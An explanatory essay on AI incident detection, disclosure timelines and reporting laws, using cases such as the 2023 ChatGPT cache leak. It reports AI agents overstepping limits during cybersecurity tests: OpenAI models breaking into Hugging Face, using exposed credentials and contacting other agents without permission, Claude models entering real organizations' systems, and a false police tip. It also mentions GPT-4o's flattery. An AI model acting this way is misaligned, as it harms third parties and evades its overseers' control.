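ChatGPT's servers kept recently used account data in a cache, which ran on the open-source software Redis, so that they did not have to query the main database for every request. The servers reached the cache through a shared pool of connections, and each connection returned replies in the order of the requests. If a server canceled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and went to the next request, even if that request came from a different user.

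Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data and caused an error. Occasionally the type matched, and the server accepted one user's data as another's.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, 2023, OpenAI changed its servers in a way that unintentionally caused many more requests to be canceled. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline later that day. Digital Trends reported in *ChatGPT was down nearly all day, chat history still in progress* that the main outage lasted from 8 a.m. to 7:54 p.m.

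OpenAI at first knew only that some users could see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. It later found that the bug might also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 and 10 a.m. that Monday. This information included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers.

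OpenAI believed that very few people's payment data had actually reached someone else. For that to happen, another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those nine hours. The company could not rule out earlier cases.

OpenAI sent the Redis maintainers a patch and tested it extensively. It added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it, searched its logs to identify affected users, and notified them. It also improved its logging and enlarged the cache to make connection errors less likely under heavy load. ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers’ payment information* reproduces the company's announcement, dated March 24, four days after the leak.

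The postmortem is unusually clear about the cause, but it gives the number of affected subscribers only as 1.2% of an unpublished total. If 500,000 subscribers had been active, that would be 6,000 people. OpenAI also gave no figure for the exposed chat titles, which were not limited to subscribers. However, a postmortem published on Monday would probably have missed the exposure of payment data.

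### OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI took a long time to recognize what its agents had done, then disclosed it within a day.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchange unauthorized messages with other agents and reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that incident did not know about the messages or understand their importance.

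The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it found that its agents had probably been involved. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

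OpenAI (2026) titled this first notice "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title did not disclose that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, though the text did. The notice also omitted the warning signs from May and June.

On July 28, OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and for a few more accounts during other tests. It also clarified that the "pre-release" model in its first notice was an internal research prototype.

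OpenAI published the full technical report on August 26. By then it could say that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, inside OpenAI. OpenAI conceded in the report that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published an independent investigation of the models' behavior on the same day.

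### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar events. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By July 24, it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. On July 27, it notified Irregular, which had built the tests, and tried to notify the three organizations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

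The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so Anthropic took up to three months to find them and another six days to disclose them. It withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims, but later released one from the case it considered most concerning.

The quick search had missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing records for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It disclosed the fourth case on September 9, after notifying everyone affected.

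In its September report, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic now concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence to the contrary and had been reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and attributed the mistake partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

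The UK AI Security Institute disclosed a separate case on August 4. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of its 43 test runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23, more than 11 weeks later. When testers can publish in their own name, the public has a source besides the developer.

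### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and that it had never reached investigators.

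Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published a report on October 9. The police learned the tip was false 81 days after the model sent it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If that is right, Anthropic notified the police less than three weeks after finding out.

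Anthropic's October 9 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), did not name the organizations involved. The company said it withheld the names to protect their systems from attack and to follow their wishes. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency concerned. The public could connect the report to Philadelphia because the police made their own statement. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

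| Incident | When it happened (2026) | Developer learned | Affected parties learned from developer | Developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April or later | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia | July 18 | Reportedly after mid-September | October 7 | October 9 |

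In every row, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to disclose it. Better monitoring would therefore have shortened the delays more than faster publication. It would also have helped the victims more, since they can't change a stolen password until somebody notices the theft.

### California, New York and the European Union

Three sets of rules now direct developers of frontier models to report certain incidents to a public authority. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, so it did not apply to any of the incidents above. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it sets out how developers can meet the EU AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

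| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No, only anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not routinely |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not routinely |

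SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

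Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also come from specified causes, such as a model's help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack it carries out without meaningful human oversight.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries, which are also confidential, give the state some information about models that never reach the public.

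New York's law largely follows California's definitions after amendments to the original bill. Its main difference is the shorter deadline.

The EU Code covers more kinds of harm and sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days.

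All three reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. A company that discovers an intrusion three months after it happened can still meet a 15-day deadline, so the rules encourage prompt reporting but do little to encourage prompt detection.

### Failures outside the reporting laws

An ordinary outage injures nobody and reveals no deception by a model, so the failure of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for several hours in December 2024 would not have met any of California's four definitions of a reportable incident. It might have counted in the EU if it had seriously and irreversibly disrupted infrastructure such as a power grid, but not merely because millions of people lost access to ChatGPT.

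The laws also would not have covered Anthropic's infrastructure bugs. They don't require anyone to tell a regulator about a wrong answer or a stray Thai character in a reply, even if it wastes a programmer's afternoon.

Privacy law fits the March 2023 leak better, because the leak exposed personal data rather than a model's weights. The EU's data protection law generally gives companies 72 hours to report such a breach to a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Many failures at AI companies resemble those of any other online business, and older laws cover them.

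GPT-4o's flattery is a harder case because journalists linked hospitalizations and deaths to ChatGPT conversations. The EU Code covers deaths and serious harm to mental health, so a developer that found a likely causal link today would have 10 or 15 days to report it, depending on the harm. California's law would probably not apply, because the model's training encouraged the flattery, so the model had not clearly escaped its developer's control. Grok's antisemitic posts did not cause the physical injury that would bring them under California's definition, but they might raise questions about fundamental rights in Europe.

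The false tip to Philadelphia police injured no one and did not deceive Anthropic. Even if it had misled a detective for a week, it would probably have fallen outside California's definition.

The Hugging Face breach comes closer to requiring a report. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, and the test was not supposed to make them attack OpenAI or Hugging Face. It is debatable whether this was deception that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If it was, the California reporting deadline would have been August 4, 15 days after OpenAI linked the breach to its agents. If the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, the deadline would have been July 25. The main model was an internal prototype, which makes it less clear whether these rules applied, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was on sale.

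OpenAI told the public before either date, but a blog post does not replace a report to the authority. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't routinely check whether a developer has filed one.

### OpenAI's written incident process

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets such obligations. The framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan that covers more than the law requires. OpenAI can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether it qualifies, rate its severity and alert the relevant teams. The company investigates the cause, scope and impact, and works on a lasting fix.

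OpenAI then decides whether it must report the incident to an authority or whether other outreach is advisable. It promises to submit any mandatory report "within the required deadlines". The framework names the Californian and European rules but does not list their deadlines, and it does not mention New York's rules.

OpenAI plans to gather information for the report from its investigation and repair work. That is realistic when the company has 15 days to report, but a two-day European deadline or a 24-hour Californian one will often arrive before the investigation has found the cause. OpenAI would then have to send a short first report and add to it later, a process the framework does not describe.

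The framework also leaves most public disclosure to OpenAI's discretion. It sets no deadline for telling affected customers and does not commit the company to publishing a postmortem. An internal retrospective is optional.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in the first step of the process within weeks after the process was published. Employees had seen the warning signs, but the information did not reach anyone who could have recognized their significance. A reporting deadline could not have helped, because nobody had yet classified the events as a reportable incident. OpenAI has since promised to centralize its incident response.

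### Five launch incidents compared

The laws cover little of what developers should tell the public after an ordinary launch failure, and a rough scoring of five incidents shows that developers' practice varies. In each category except speed, two points mean specific information, one means partial information, and zero means almost none. For speed, a public statement within a week of the fault's start earns two points, one within a month earns one, and a later one earns zero. For follow-up, a later account with new findings earns two points, and promises or brief updates earn one.

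| Incident | Speed | Cause | Numbers affected | Remedy | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5's broken switcher, August 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August 2025 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra rollout, September 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

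The scores are judgments, and a different weighting would change the order. For example, someone deciding whether to trust Claude's answers during August 2025 would value prompt disclosure over a thorough explanation in September.

The scores differ more clearly between columns than between rows. The developers earned nine of ten possible points for describing remedies but only two for reporting how many people were affected. Companies have more incentive to describe a remedy, which reflects well on them, than to disclose a large number of victims. Sometimes a company also does not know how many people were affected, as was the case with OpenAI and its model's flattering replies.

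OpenAI scored highest for GPT-4o because it published a short explanation first and a longer one a few days later. Altman's posts about GPT-5 and Astra were as fast, but OpenAI did not follow them with a comparable postmortem. Anthropic waited to publish an explanation until it understood three overlapping faults, and users spent weeks wondering whether they were imagining the problem.

### Reasons to hold details back

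Security is the best reason to leave details out of a disclosure, since describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face did not name the third-party product whose flaw its models had exploited. OpenAI named the product a week later, after telling the vendor. The delay protected the vendor's other customers without hiding the incident from them.

Developers can withhold victims' names and still publish dates, the number of organizations affected and the severity of the harm. But anonymity makes a report harder to check. Philadelphia police could confirm that the false tip had reached only a spam folder, but outsiders have only Anthropic's assessment of most of the unnamed cases.

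Liability is a weaker reason for withholding details from the public's point of view, because silence mainly protects the company. Customers and victims can use a detailed admission in a lawsuit. According to OpenAI's technical report, outside lawyers took part in the response, and the company hired experts to assist those lawyers. American courts often let companies keep such work confidential. OpenAI still published a long report, so legal caution does not have to prevent disclosure. But a company that expects every admission to cost it money may investigate less or write less down.

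Developers have good reason to be cautious about causes while an investigation is unfinished. Anthropic's July account of what its models believed turned out to be too favorable to the models, and the number of cases rose from three to four. But most of the facts the victims needed, such as what the models had done to their systems, were available within days. Anthropic could have published those facts and left open the question of what the models believed.

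The events of July 2026 are strong evidence for early disclosure. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's first notice, and found organizations that did not know Claude had entered their systems. If OpenAI had said nothing until its technical report was ready on August 26, Anthropic might have started five weeks later. OpenAI's notice was short and partly unclear, but other developers could learn from it what to look for.

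Companies that disclose failures early may also look less safe than companies that never search for failures and so have none to report. Anthropic found its cases because it reviewed its records, and Axios reported that Meta had also disclosed that one of its models hacked real systems during testing. Counts of disclosed incidents are therefore a poor way to compare companies unless each company also publishes how many test runs it reviewed and how it searched them.
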